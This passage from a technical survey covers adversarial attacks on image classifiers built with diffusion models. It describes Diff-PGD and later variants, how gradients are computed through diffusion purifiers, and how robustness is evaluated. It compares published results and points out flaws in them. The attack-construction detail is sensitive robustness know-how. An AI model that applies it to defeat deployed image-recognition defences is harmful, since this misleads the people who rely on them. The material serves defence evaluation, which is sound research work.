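which moves the image itself towards the data manifold and needs no derivatives of the denoiser. Diff-PGD discards the denoised image once it has computed the loss and the gradient. The only projection in its update is the clip to the budget, exactly as in PGD. The denoiser changes the function that the attacker climbs and leaves the set of allowed images as it was.

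As a result, x⁽ⁱ⁾ can drift off the manifold, and the sign function makes this likely. Suppose the data lie along a line in the direction (3, 1), so that an ideal denoiser at low noise passes back only gradients in that direction. Taking signs turns (3, 1) into (1, 1), and the component of this step perpendicular to the line is about 45 per cent of the step's length. The next denoising removes that component before the classifier is applied, so the loss gradient does not correct it. Real manifolds are not aligned with the pixel axes either, which probably explains some of the noise in x⁽ⁿ⁾.

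The resemblance between denoising and projection does not by itself extend convergence results for projected gradient methods to Diff-PGD. A convergence analysis of Diff-PGD would have to study sign steps on a random, non-concave objective within a box of allowed pixel values.

### Masks, styles and printed patches

Sometimes the attacker may change only part of an image. Xue and colleagues handle this with a mask M that equals 1 inside the permitted region and 0 outside. Simply masking the final perturbation would leave the denoiser free to redraw the surroundings during the reverse process, and the patch would then match a background that is not in the finished picture. Their masked variant, Diff-rPGD, instead resets the outside pixels after every reverse step:

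x_k ← M ∘ x_k + (1 − M) ∘ (x⁽ⁱ⁾ + σ_k z),

where ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel and z is fresh noise. The denoiser thus always sees the true surroundings at the right noise level and can fit the patch to them. Before classification, the attacker puts the clean pixels back outside the region, and the sign step changes only pixels inside it. If M is 1 everywhere, the method is ordinary Diff-PGD. In the ImageNet tests the region was a randomly placed square with sides 0.4 times those of the image, or 16 per cent of its area. The evidence that it blends in better than a masked PGD patch consists of example pictures.

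The same masking supports attacks in a chosen style, such as repainting a car door in the manner of a reference photograph. An earlier method, AdvCam, minimised a weighted sum of losses for style, attack and realism, but the weights were hard to balance because the terms conflict. Xue and colleagues instead run a style transfer first, without an attack, matching the image to the reference through the feature correlations of VGG-19, a standard image classifier. Diff-rPGD then starts from the styled image and makes it adversarial.

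Since the denoiser keeps the image realistic, the second stage needs only the attack loss. The denoiser can also clean up a poor style transfer, such as when the reference shows only a fragment of the object, and the paper suggests adjusting K in such cases. The separation between the stages is therefore incomplete, because a denoiser strong enough to repair artefacts can also remove some of the style. The comparison with AdvCam again relies on examples, so it supports the claim of easier tuning better than any claim about success rates.

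For printed patches, the method drops the pixel budget and trains the denoised patch across simulated changes in viewing conditions.

### The 2023 experiments

The main tests used ResNet-50 as the victim model and 250 random images from the ImageNet validation set. Diff-PGD and PGD used the same step size, number of iterations and budget of 16/255.

Diff-PGD needed more than five iterations to reach a high success rate on ResNet-50. On two vision transformers, ViT-Base and BEiT-Large, it reached 100 and 99.6 per cent after ten iterations, and halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 made no difference. A version that approximates the gradient to save compute reached 99.6 per cent on ResNet-50. White-box PGD also succeeds almost every time on undefended classifiers, so these figures show only that the denoiser does little to reduce the success rate.

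The differences between clean and denoised Diff-PGD images are smoother than the noise PGD adds, and they follow the objects in the picture. Xue and colleagues also surveyed 87 people, most of whom did not know about adversarial attacks. For each of ten photographs, participants saw clean, PGD and Diff-PGD versions in random order and ticked every one that looked realistic. They ticked Diff-PGD images more often than PGD images. This supports the claim about realism, but the survey used only ten photographs and compared Diff-PGD with no attack other than PGD.

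The transfer tests used images made against ResNet-50 to attack ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and two wide residual networks, WRN-50 and WRN-101. Both Diff-PGD outputs fooled these models more often than PGD images did, and also did so at budgets of 8/255 and 32/255. The perturbed output was much better than the other images at fooling a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks. But all these networks belong to the same family as the surrogate. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) uses Diff-PGD as a baseline and also tests transfer from ResNet-50 only to other residual networks.

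In the purification test, the attack used two of DDIM's 50 steps and the purifier used five, so the purifier's noise was more than twice as strong as the attack's. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded after purification, including the ResNet-50 results mentioned earlier.

| Classifier behind the purifier | PGD | Diff-PGD, perturbed image | Diff-PGD, denoised image |
|---|---|---|---|
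| ResNet-50 (the model attacked) | 35 | 88 | 72 |
| ResNet-101 | 18 | 38 | 36 |
| ResNet-18 | 26 | 36 | 37 |
| WRN-50 | 20 | 32 | 36 |
| WRN-101 | 17 | 28 | 36 |

The perturbed image beats PGD by 53 points on ResNet-50, but by only 10 to 20 points on the other four classifiers. The 53-point lead therefore applies to an attacker who knows the classifier and has trained against a similar purifier. Without knowledge of the classifier, Diff-PGD still does better than PGD but fails on more than 60 per cent of images. The perturbed image beats the denoised one on only the two classifiers at the top of the table. The perturbed image was made to fool ResNet-50 after one round of denoising, whereas the purifier puts the denoised image through a second round.

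### What later comparisons found

Newer tests confirm Diff-PGD's advantage over PGD but put it well behind the best attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on eight purifiers, each placed in front of the same ResNet-50. The attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier, and used a three-step DDIM purifier as a surrogate. The attacks ran for 40 iterations with a budget of only 4/255, on 500 images that every system had classified correctly before the attack.

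Averaged over the eight purifiers, PGD succeeded on 16 per cent of images and Diff-PGD on 66 per cent. Against DiffPure, the rates were 6 and 49 per cent. On the bare classifier, PGD succeeded on 100 per cent and Diff-PGD on only 69 per cent. At least at this small budget, designing the attack to survive purification makes it less effective when there is no purifier.

The best attack in the comparison, which Wang and colleagues call PGDTransfer, averaged 80 per cent across the purifiers. It is nearly the same as Diff-PGD, except that each iteration averages the denoised loss over five noise draws instead of using one, and the attack keeps the best image found so far. In a separate test of the number of draws, going from one to five raised success against DiffPure from 49.0 to 63.6 per cent and against the bare classifier from 69.0 to 87.6 per cent. Ten draws added at most four points, but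 the time per image rose from 2.3 to 21.4 minutes because the computation no longer fitted in memory all at once.

The number of denoising steps mattered less than the number of draws. With five draws, a single denoising step achieved 57.6 per cent against DiffPure, more than Diff-PGD managed with three steps and one draw. A fresh random draw at each iteration makes the gradient noisy, and the sign function gives a weak, noisy component the same weight as a strong one. Averaging the gradients over several draws before taking the sign reduces this noise.

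The methods differ more on targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. At ε = 16/255, PGD never produced the target label against DiffPure, while Diff-PGD did so for 34 per cent of images and PGDTransfer for 66 per cent. For untargeted attacks, this 2023 setting is now a weak test of how well an attack survives purification, because PGDTransfer succeeded on every image against all eight purifiers.

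Transfer to different kinds of classifier is a harder test, and Diff-PGD looks weaker on it. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added momentum to Diff-PGD, so that each step also uses accumulated past gradients, and tested it on 1,000 images. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled the larger ResNet-152 on 78.9 per cent of images, but it fooled two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, on only 30.3 and 26.5 per cent. These transformers misclassify 8.9 and 3.5 per cent of the clean images even without an attack. The residual networks in the 2023 test were therefore easy targets.

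Across nine unseen models, the momentum version averaged 57.5 per cent. ACA, an attack that searches a diffusion model's latent variables, reached 59.5 per cent, and the strongest version of Jiang and colleagues' method reached 88.0 per cent. With ViT-B as the surrogate and DiffPure in front of a different classifier, Diff-PGD fell to 27.4 per cent, while ACA reached 63.7 per cent. The error rate on clean images was 15.4 per cent.

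These attacks work under different constraints, however. ACA and the method of Jiang and colleagues do not limit the change to each pixel, so they have more room to fool the classifier. Jiang and colleagues describe Diff-PGD as a pixel perturbation followed by diffusion-based translation, so they presumably scored its denoised output, which is not bound by that limit either. *DPAC* (2025), which generates adversarial images from scratch, leaves Diff-PGD out of its comparison because Diff-PGD needs a source image to edit.

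The results on appearance are also mixed. Diff-PGD scored 0.71 on structural similarity to the original image, compared with 0.61 for ACA and 0.69 for the strongest attack. But its automatic rating for aesthetic quality was the lowest reported, 4.69 compared with 4.99 for clean images, and Jiang and colleagues call its perturbations noticeable.

### Denoising at random iterations

*Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) uses the denoiser more sparingly. At each iteration, the attack denoises the perturbed image with probability p before giving it to the model. To denoise, it adds noise and calls the denoiser once, with no chain of reverse steps. The noise level can be fixed or drawn at random from a range. The rest is a standard attack with sign steps and a pixel budget, and the attacker keeps only the perturbed image. The denoiser is meant to prepare the attack for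 a purifier rather than make the image look realistic.

For a fixed noise level, the expected gradient before the sign step is

(1 − p) ∇L(f(x⁽ⁱ⁾), y) + p E[ ∇L(f(D(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + σz, σ)), y) ].

If each step applies the denoiser with probability p, then p = 0 gives PGD and p = 1 gives Diff-PGD with a single denoising step. An intermediate value is a hedge for when the attacker doesn't know whether the victim uses a purifier. The attack takes the sign of the gradient after each random choice, so it only roughly optimizes the weighted average of the losses with and without the denoiser.

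Belousov and colleagues tested the method on DINOv2, a pretrained image model whose features can be used for many tasks by adding small networks. The attack ran for 50 iterations with a budget of 3/255. They denoised at step 10 or step 396, where σ is about 0.04 and about 2.0 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. The defences used the same two levels, again with a single denoising step. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent on PascalVOC, a set of everyday photographs. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

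| Denoising during the PGD attack | No defence | Low-noise defence | High-noise defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.9 | 95.5 | 80.6 |
| Never (p = 0) | 0.0 | 46.3 | 79.4 |
| Low noise, p = 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.4 |
| Low noise, p = 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.8 |
| High noise, p = 0.5 | 0.0 | 52.3 | 75.2 |
| High noise, p = 1 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 64.5 |

Low-noise denoising defeats the low-noise defence completely, whether the attacker applies it at every iteration or randomly half the time. Applying it randomly therefore has little benefit here beyond fewer calls to the denoiser. In image retrieval, a different task, denoising at every iteration was slightly stronger against this defence.

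At high noise the choice of p matters a great deal. With σ at 2.0, an attack that denoises at every iteration barely affects an undefended model, leaving accuracy at 93.3 per cent. The denoiser alters the image so heavily that the attacker follows a gradient computed for a picture the undefended model never sees. Denoising half the time avoids this failure, because the other iterations attack the model directly. Against the high-noise defence, however, denoising at every iteration was the strongest of these attacks. It cut accuracy from 80.6 to 64.5 per cent, while the version with p = 0.5 cut it only to 75.2. This result contradicts Belousov and colleagues' own claim that high-noise denoising at every iteration is ineffective whatever the defence.

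Drawing the noise level at random between steps 10 and 396 did not resolve the conflict. With p = 0.5, this attack reduced the accuracy of the low-noise defence to 28.6 per cent and that of the high-noise defence to 77.2 per cent. An attack matched to the defence reduced accuracy further in both cases.

The benefit of denoising also depends on the attack it is added to. SIA, an existing method that randomly resizes, flips and otherwise transforms the image at each iteration, cut accuracy behind the low-noise defence to 2.2 per cent without a diffusion model. Adding low-noise denoising weakened the attack slightly, raising accuracy to 3.7 per cent with p = 0.5 and 6.2 per cent with p = 1.

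## Computing gradients through many denoising steps

Diff-PGD saved memory by running only three reverse steps in its main experiments. But DiffPure takes 100 steps on CIFAR-10, and a white-box attacker needs the gradient through all of them. Most methods for computing such gradients therefore come from work on breaking purifiers, where the classifier's accuracy under attack is a simple measure of how useful the gradient was.

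### The chain rule and its costs

The purifier starts from the noisy image x_K = x + σ_K z. Write each reverse step as xₜ₋₁ = Fₜ(xₜ, wₜ), where wₜ is the fresh noise, if any. Let gₜ be the gradient of the attack loss with respect to xₜ. The chain rule gives

gₜ = Jₜᵀ gₜ₋₁,

where Jₜ is the matrix of derivatives of Fₜ at xₜ. The attacker computes g₀, the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies the rule K times. Because x_K is just x plus noise, g_K is also the gradient with respect to x.

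Software computes the product Jₜᵀgₜ₋₁ by running backwards through the network, without ever building the matrix Jₜ. This requires the activations, the intermediate values from the forward run. Ordinary backpropagation stores the activations of all K steps, so memory use grows in proportion to K. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of memory on CIFAR-10.

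The gradient can also shrink or grow as it passes back through the denoising steps. A DDIM step moves the image a fraction βₜ towards the denoised one, so in a direction where the denoiser's Jacobian has eigenvalue λ, the step multiplies the gradient by 1 − βₜ + βₜλ. If the direction stays the same from step to step, these factors multiply together. In directions off the data manifold, λ is near 0 and the product is roughly the last noise level divided by the first. Going from step 100 to step 1 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, where σ falls from 0.34 to 0.01, leaves about 3 per cent of the gradient. DDPM squares this ratio, which leaves about 0.1 per cent. In directions along the manifold, λ is near 1 and the gradient stays almost unchanged. Between two clusters of data, λ can exceed 1. If it stayed at 4 for ten steps that each cut the noise by 10 per cent, the gradient would grow almost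 fourteenfold.

The random noise determines which regions the image passes through, so two runs from the same input can produce gradients of very different size and direction.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) blamed vanishing and exploding gradients for the failure of earlier attacks on purifiers. It pointed out that hundreds of steps through a network with tens of layers make a computation thousands of layers deep. A uniformly small gradient would not hurt PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient's components, unless rounding errors were larger than the gradient itself. Later results with exact gradients suggest that depth was not the main obstacle.

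### Ways to save memory

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to differentiate a shorter process. Lee and Kim start from the same noise level as the purifier but denoise in fewer steps, and backpropagate through those. This gives the exact gradient of a slightly different purifier. The attacker uses this gradient only to update the image, then tests the finished image against the full defence.

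Nie and colleagues evaluated DiffPure with the adjoint method. It treats the reverse process as a stochastic differential equation (SDE), a continuous-time process with random noise, whose gradient follows a second equation. A numerical solver starts at the purified image and runs both equations back towards the noisy image, rebuilding the intermediate images along the way. The method is exact in continuous time, but with finite steps the rebuilt images can differ from the originals, in which case the solver evaluates the derivatives at the wrong points. Lee and Kim compared the two approaches on DiffPure, using PGD with 200 iterations. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38 per cent against adjoint gradients and 46.84 per cent against gradients from the shorter process.

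Checkpointing avoids the approximation. The attacker runs the purifier once and saves only the image at each step. Then, for each step from last to first, they reload the saved image, rerun the step, backpropagate through it and discard its activations. Storing 101 CIFAR-10 images at 32-bit precision takes only about 1.2 megabytes. Du and colleagues measured constant memory use and about twice the running time of ordinary backpropagation, and their gradients matched the exact ones to within about one part in a million. The segment-wise backpropagation of Kang and colleagues follows the same procedure.

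A cruder option, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the purifier forwards but replaces its derivative with a simpler one, usually the identity matrix. The attacker then takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies it directly to the input.

| Method | Keeps in memory | Recomputes | Approximates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | Activations of every step | Nothing | Nothing |
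| Fewer steps | Activations of a few steps | Nothing | The reverse process |
| Adjoint equation | The final image and the random path | Intermediate images, backwards | Those images and the gradient, through solver error |
| Checkpointing, segment-wise backpropagation | One image per step and the activations of one step | Every step, once | Nothing |
| BPDA with the identity | The purified image and the classifier's activations | Nothing | The purifier's whole derivative |

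Kang and colleagues also changed the loss. Their attack, DiffAttack, maximises the classification loss plus a multiple of

E[ α(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ) ],

where xₜ is the noisy image on the way up, x′ₜ is the image at the same noise level on the way down, d is a distance and α(t) a weight. This term pushes the reverse process away from the path the image took while gaining noise. Part of the loss now sits at intermediate steps, so its gradient has fewer steps to travel. Spreading the term evenly over the steps worked better than concentrating it near the start or the end.

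Kang and colleagues support the term with a theorem that bounds the total variation distance between the forward and reverse distributions by the denoiser's score error, the size of the perturbation and a reconstruction error. If the two distributions are far apart, at least one of these must be large. But the attack maximises a distance between images, which the theorem does not bound, and a classifier can still label a badly reconstructed image correctly.

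*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports that DiffAttack used adjoint gradients against DiffPure, despite having a segment-wise method of its own, and Du and colleagues say the same. DiffAttack's results on DiffPure therefore do not test exact gradients.

Exact methods can also give wrong gradients because of implementation errors. Kassis et al. found that a common SDE library stores time in a different data type from the one recomputation code may use, so the two passes can call the denoiser at slightly different diffusion times. On one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error exceeded 90 per cent of the gradient's length once the process covered 3 per cent of the full diffusion time, and reached about 100 per cent at DiffPure's setting of 10 per cent. They also found that the code for DiffHammer, a later attack, applied the derivatives of coarse steps to images saved from fine ones.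 Papers that report "full gradients" may therefore have used quite different gradients.

### Averaging over random draws

Even an exact gradient describes only one random run of the purifier, so attackers average over several noise draws, as PGDTransfer does. With N draws, this expectation over transformation (EOT) gives

ḡ = (1/N)(g⁽¹⁾ + … + g⁽ᴺ⁾).

The random error in ḡ shrinks like 1/√N, so going from 10 draws to 64 reduces it by a factor of about 2.5. Kassis and colleagues computed ḡ twenty times for each of several values of N on one CIFAR-10 image defended by DiffPure. The spread of the twenty estimates fell quickly up to about 64 draws and changed little after that. Most earlier attacks used 10 to 20 draws.

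Random purification also complicates evaluation after the attack, because the measured robustness depends on how many purifications are run and how their results are combined. Let q be the probability that one random purification of a given image leads to the wrong label. If q = 0.1, a single test finds the image correctly classified 90 per cent of the time. If the attacker may submit the image ten times and needs one success, the defence holds only 35 per cent of the time. A majority vote over 50 purifications is right almost always. At q = 0.6, a single purification is right 40 per cent of the time, but the vote is right less than 10 per cent of the time.

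Averaging the classifier's outputs over repeated purifications works much like a vote, so it helps on images that the defence usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. When Du and colleagues averaged over 50 purifications, accuracy on clean images rose from 89.00 to 93.33 per cent, while accuracy under their attack fell from 45.69 to 42.75 per cent.

Purifying each of many images once gives an unbiased estimate of the average accuracy of a defence that purifies once, so Kassis and colleagues go too far, for that purpose, in calling such a test statistically invalid. The estimate is noisy, however. In three trials on 60 images, Du and colleagues measured 48.3, 56.7 and 58.3 per cent with one purification per image. With 50 purifications, the results ranged from 55.0 to 58.3 per cent. A single test also cannot show how well the defence resists an attacker who keeps resubmitting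 the same image.

Scoring during the attack causes a larger distortion. If the evaluator checks the image at each of 100 iterations and records a success at the first wrong label, an image with a q = 0.05 chance of a wrong label at each check would count as broken more than 99 per cent of the time, even if the attack had changed nothing. Du and colleagues instead save the attacked images and purify them again after the attack. For one slow purifier, this separate check took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for repeating the whole evaluation.

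### From 70.64 to 42.75 per cent

The table lists successive evaluations of the SDE version of DiffPure, placed in front of WideResNet-28-10, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier. All use a perturbation budget of 8/255, and accuracy is in per cent.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Images | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | 512 | One purification | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Fewer steps | 512 | One purification, mean of five runs | 46.84 |
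| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Adjoint, with the extra loss | Probably 64 or a small multiple | During the attack | 46.88 |
| The same attack, retested by Du and colleagues | Adjoint, with the extra loss | 510 | 50 purifications | 61.57 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointing | 256 | One purification | 48.05 |
| Du and colleagues, May 2026 | Checkpointing | 510 | One purification | 45.69 |
| Du and colleagues, May 2026 | Checkpointing | 510 | 50 purifications | 42.75 |

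Kang and colleagues appear to have tested on 64 images, since all six accuracies they report for this type of purifier are whole multiples of 1/64. The standard error would then be about 6 percentage points.

Most of the fall came in 2023, when Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint gradient with an approximate but better one. Exact gradients have since lowered the results by a few points at most. The single-purification results from 2023 onwards lie between 45.69 and 48.05 per cent. Sampling error alone is about 2 points with 510 images and 3 with 256, so the differences in the table are too small to rank those attacks. The attacks also used different amounts of computation. Kassis and colleagues ran 10 iterations with 128 draws per iteration, Du and colleagues ran 100 with 20, and Lee and Kim ran 200 with 20.

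The last row is lower partly because of the scoring. The drop from 70.64 to 42.75 reflects both a better attack and a different definition of the defence, which purifies each image 50 times. With a single purification, the drop is from 70.64 to 45.69, though these two figures come from different samples of images.

DiffAttack's result can depend substantially on how it is scored. The published figure of 46.88 per cent rose to 55.49 per cent when Du and colleagues retested saved images with one purification, and to 61.57 per cent with 50. They attribute the gap to the validation procedure, though different test images may also have contributed.

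Comparisons on the same images are better evidence for exact gradients. Using PGD on their 510 images, Du and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 50.59 per cent with the shorter process and 41.76 per cent with checkpointing, both after 50 purifications. The defences were not identical, however, as clean accuracy was 87.06 per cent in the first test and 93.33 per cent in the second. The shorter process took about 4 minutes per image and checkpointing took 18, so Lee and Kim's method is still a reasonable choice for a quick check of a new defence.

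In the same retest, the adjoint attack barely reduced accuracy, from 93.33 per cent to 91.67 per cent on a small sample. BPDA did little better, leaving accuracy at 86.08 per cent on the full sample.

ImageNet results follow the same pattern. At a budget of 4/255 with ResNet-50, Nie and colleagues reported 40.93 per cent, whereas Du and colleagues measured 22 per cent on 100 images.

### The theorem in DiffBreak

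Kassis and colleagues go beyond better measurements and argue that these gradients attack the diffusion model itself. Let e(x̂) be the probability that the classifier gives to wrong labels on a purified image x̂, and let p(x̂ | x) be the distribution of purified images for the input x. The attacker maximises

Q(x) = ∫ e(x̂) p(x̂ | x) dx̂.

The input x appears only in p, so

∇Q(x) = ∫ e(x̂) ∇p(x̂ | x) dx̂.

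In this form the classifier only assigns a weight to each possible output, and the gradient acts by making the outputs with high weight more likely. Kassis and colleagues then write x̂ as a function R(x, w) of the input and all the random noise w, which turns the same gradient into

∇Q(x) = E[ J_Rᵀ ∇e(x̂) ],

where J_R is the derivative of R with respect to x. This is what backpropagation with averaging estimates. They conclude that the ordinary attack steers the purifier towards an adversarial output distribution, and that it targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier.

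The calculation is correct, but "rather than" is too strong, because the two formulas are equal and the classifier's gradient ∇e appears explicitly in the second. The theorem also wrongly describes the attack as optimising the denoiser's weights. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the input, which changes the denoiser's outputs.

Kassis and colleagues present the theorem as a refutation of the idea that purifiers project inputs onto the data manifold. An ideal purifier offers a test. Starting from the noisy image u = x + σz, its output is a random draw from the clean images that could have produced u. The derivative behind the denoiser's Jacobian formula then gives

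∇E[ e(x̂) | u ] = Cov[ x̂, e(x̂) | u ]/σ².

The gradient points towards the realistic images that the classifier most often gets wrong. Every output is realistic by construction, but the attack still shifts the output distribution exactly as the theorem describes. The theorem therefore also holds for a perfect purifier, so it cannot refute projection.

It does undermine the claim that projecting an input onto the data makes it safe. In the earlier example, the data lie on the horizontal axis and denoising multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 0.8. On average, the purifier moves the clean point (2, 0) to (1.6, 0) and the attacked point (1.8, 0) to (1.44, 0). Both outputs stay on the axis, but a classifier whose decision boundary crosses it at 1.5 would label them differently.

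A real denoiser is imperfect, and an attack may well push it into producing unrealistic images. Showing this would require measuring how realistic the purified images are, but the main experiments in *DiffBreak* count labels, so their results are consistent with both explanations.

Kassis and colleagues also predicted from the theorem that correct gradients would make special tricks unnecessary. They reran DiffAttack and DiffHammer with corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. DiffHammer concentrates on purification paths identified as vulnerable. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy in per cent over ten purifications, with a budget of 8/255.

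| Attack, with corrected gradients | Correct on all ten | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| DiffAttack | 15.63 | 39.45 |
| DiffHammer | 10.16 | 38.28 |

The majority-vote column supports the prediction. In the other column, DiffHammer is ahead by 7 points, or 18 images. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, which is less convincing for 18 images than for the 4 that separate DiffAttack from the standard attack. In other tests, the tricks weakened the attack. Against GDMP, a purifier that steers each reverse step to keep the result similar to the input, majority-vote accuracy was 25.39 per cent under DiffHammer and 16.8 per cent under the standard attack. On ImageNet, with a transformer classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy was 42.21 per cent under DiffAttack and 32.81 per cent under the standard attack.

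### When gradients carry little signal

Some purifiers have looked strong because the attacker's gradient was almost unrelated to the defence. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, adjusting each reverse step by the gradient of a distance to the input. Differentiating through this adjustment requires second derivatives, which standard software omits by default. Its designers reported 92.67 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the missing terms restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78 per cent by majority vote over 128 purifications. They also report 2.73 per cent when a single error among the 128 counts as a failure, but almost any randomised defence would fail such a strict test.

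Du and colleagues met the same difficulty in a purifier that uses no diffusion model and instead takes 1,500 noisy steps down the gradient of a learned energy function. Its network used piecewise-linear activations, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so they trained a version with smooth activations. That version kept 49.80 per cent accuracy against BPDA but only 6.08 per cent against attacks using exact gradients. This is strong evidence that BPDA can overstate robustness, although they tested a modified purifier rather than the original.

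A correctly computed gradient can still be useless to an attacker. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) tested learned image compressors as purifiers on ImageNet. One compressor, Hyperprior, kept 77.84 per cent accuracy after 400 PGD iterations at a budget of 16/255, barely below its clean accuracy of 79.20 per cent. Replacing its gradient with random noise gave 76.58 per cent, so the true gradient was no better than noise. When the attack instead used gradients from a small network trained to imitate the compressor, accuracy fell to 0.98 per cent at a budget of only 4/255.

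### Accuracy that survives

Other defences did keep some accuracy under attacks with informative gradients. Räber and colleagues compared two settings of CRDR, a compressor that can fill in more or less realistic detail. Under a 400-iteration attack at 4/255, the high-realism version kept 19.22 per cent accuracy and the low-realism version 7.68 per cent. They argue that realism itself makes attacks harder. Part of the gap reflects the high-realism version's higher clean accuracy (62.02 per cent, compared with 46.14), but it also kept a larger share of that accuracy, 31 per cent compared with 17.

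The number of iterations mattered just as much. After ten iterations the realistic version still had 36.10 per cent, nearly twice its final figure. Räber and colleagues rate CRDR as comparable to diffusion purifiers based on a ten-iteration test, which is too short to show whether it is.

Lee and Kim proposed a stronger diffusion defence that purifies each image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more later, and combines ten such runs. It kept 55.82 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255, about 9 points more than DiffPure in the same test. But the attack used gradients from a shorter process than the defence runs, and Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim designed no new attack against their own defence. Accuracy under such an attack is only an upper bound on true robustness. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their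 own tests of diffusion purifiers in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*.

With majority voting, DiffPure keeps the 39.45 per cent robust accuracy shown in the table above. Kassis and colleagues suspect that the purifier's noise masks the fine, pixel-by-pixel changes that PGD makes, so they built an attack that passes its changes through learned smoothing filters, which make neighbouring pixels change together. Under this attack, the same classifier's robust accuracy was 3.13 per cent, with 128 draws per gradient and a vote over 128 purifications. The attack limits a learned measure of visual difference instead of the change to each pixel, so this result does not show how far the 39.45 per cent could fall within the 8/255 budget.

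## Adding the attack gradient during reverse diffusion

Diff-PGD and the attacks on purifiers denoise a whole image and then backpropagate the loss through the denoising steps to the input. An attacker can avoid that long backward pass by nudging the image at each denoising step towards one that fools the target model. The usual justification is that this samples from a distribution of adversarial images.

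### A distribution of adversarial images

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, define this distribution as a product. Let v be a candidate image, x the clean original and y* the wrong label that the attacker wants. Then

p_adv(v) ∝ p_vic(v) · p_dis(v),

where p_vic is high for images that the victim model assigns to y*, and p_dis is high for images close to x. In the simplest version,

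p_vic(v) ∝ exp(−c L(f(v), y*)) and p_dis(v) ∝ exp(−b d(v, x)),

with d a distance and c and b positive weights. When L is the cross-entropy loss, p_vic is proportional to the victim's probability for y*, raised to the power c.

The negative logarithm of the product is c L(f(v), y*) + b d(v, x), up to a constant. Minimising this sum is an old way to construct adversarial examples that replaces the hard perturbation budget with a penalty on distance. Sampling from p_adv favours images with a low sum but does not necessarily return the one with the lowest.

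Suppose that, for a single pixel, p_dis is a Gaussian centred on the clean value 0 with standard deviation 0.1, and the logarithm of p_vic rises with slope 5. Their product, p_adv, is also a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, but its mean is shifted by the variance times the slope, 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. If the victim's answer changes when the pixel exceeds 0.1, a sample from p_dis succeeds 16 per cent of the time and a sample from p_adv 31 per cent of the time.

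The formulation is useful because p_dis need not come from a distance. For photographs, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model on the original image, so that its samples are variations on that image. For handwritten digits, they train a different kind of generative model on shifted, rotated and warped copies of the original, which lets the attacker decide which changes preserve the meaning. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) replaces the single original with a set of images of the same concept.

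### Langevin sampling and its guarantee

Write U(v) for the sum c L(f(v), y*) + b d(v, x). Langevin sampling takes gradient steps on U and adds random noise to each:

v⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ v⁽ⁱ⁾ − η ∇U(v⁽ⁱ⁾) + √(2η) w ],

where w is fresh Gaussian noise and Π clips every pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1. Apart from the noise, this is projected gradient descent with a penalty in place of the budget and without the sign function. The theorem of Zhang, Zhang and Wischik states that samples from p_adv have the same distribution as adversarial examples produced by this box-constrained Langevin method.

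The theorem holds only in a limit, and its proof takes the convergence from Lamperski (2020), in *Projected Stochastic Gradient Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling and Non-Convex Learning*. Lamperski covers non-convex functions on a bounded convex set, which suits a classifier's loss on a box of pixel values. If the attacker fixes the number of steps N in advance and sets η proportional to (log N)/N, the distance between the distribution of the final iterate and the target distribution is at most a constant times

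N^(−1/4) (log N)^(1/2).

The bound is on the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Halving the bound takes more than 16 times as many steps. With a fixed step size the bound never reaches zero, so running the sampler for longer does not guarantee reaching p_adv exactly.

The gradient of U must also be Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved. Networks such as ResNet-50 violate this condition because their activation functions have kinks, where the gradient jumps. Even for a smooth network, the constant in the general case contains the factor exp(3ℓ·diam²/4), where diam is the diameter of the allowed set. The box for a CIFAR-10 image has a squared diameter of 3072, so with ℓ = 1 this factor is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Lamperski's faster regime requires ℓ·diam² to be below 8, which would make the gradient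 almost constant across the box. Real runs may converge much sooner than these worst-case bounds, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Converging to a distribution also differs from finding the best adversarial example, because each iterate of a converged chain is a random draw, and most draws are not at the minimum of U. Targeting exp(−κU) with a large κ concentrates the samples near the minimum, in effect by reducing the noise. Lamperski bounds the expected excess over the minimum by a multiple of the Wasserstein distance plus n log(C max(1, κ))/κ, where n is the number of pixel values and C is a constant. At κ = 1, which corresponds to p_adv, the second term grows with n, and more steps do not reduce it. Raising κ shrinks this term but makes the constant in the convergence rate grow exponentially. The resulting guarantee for near-optimal points requires a number of steps that grows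 slightly faster than exponentially in n.

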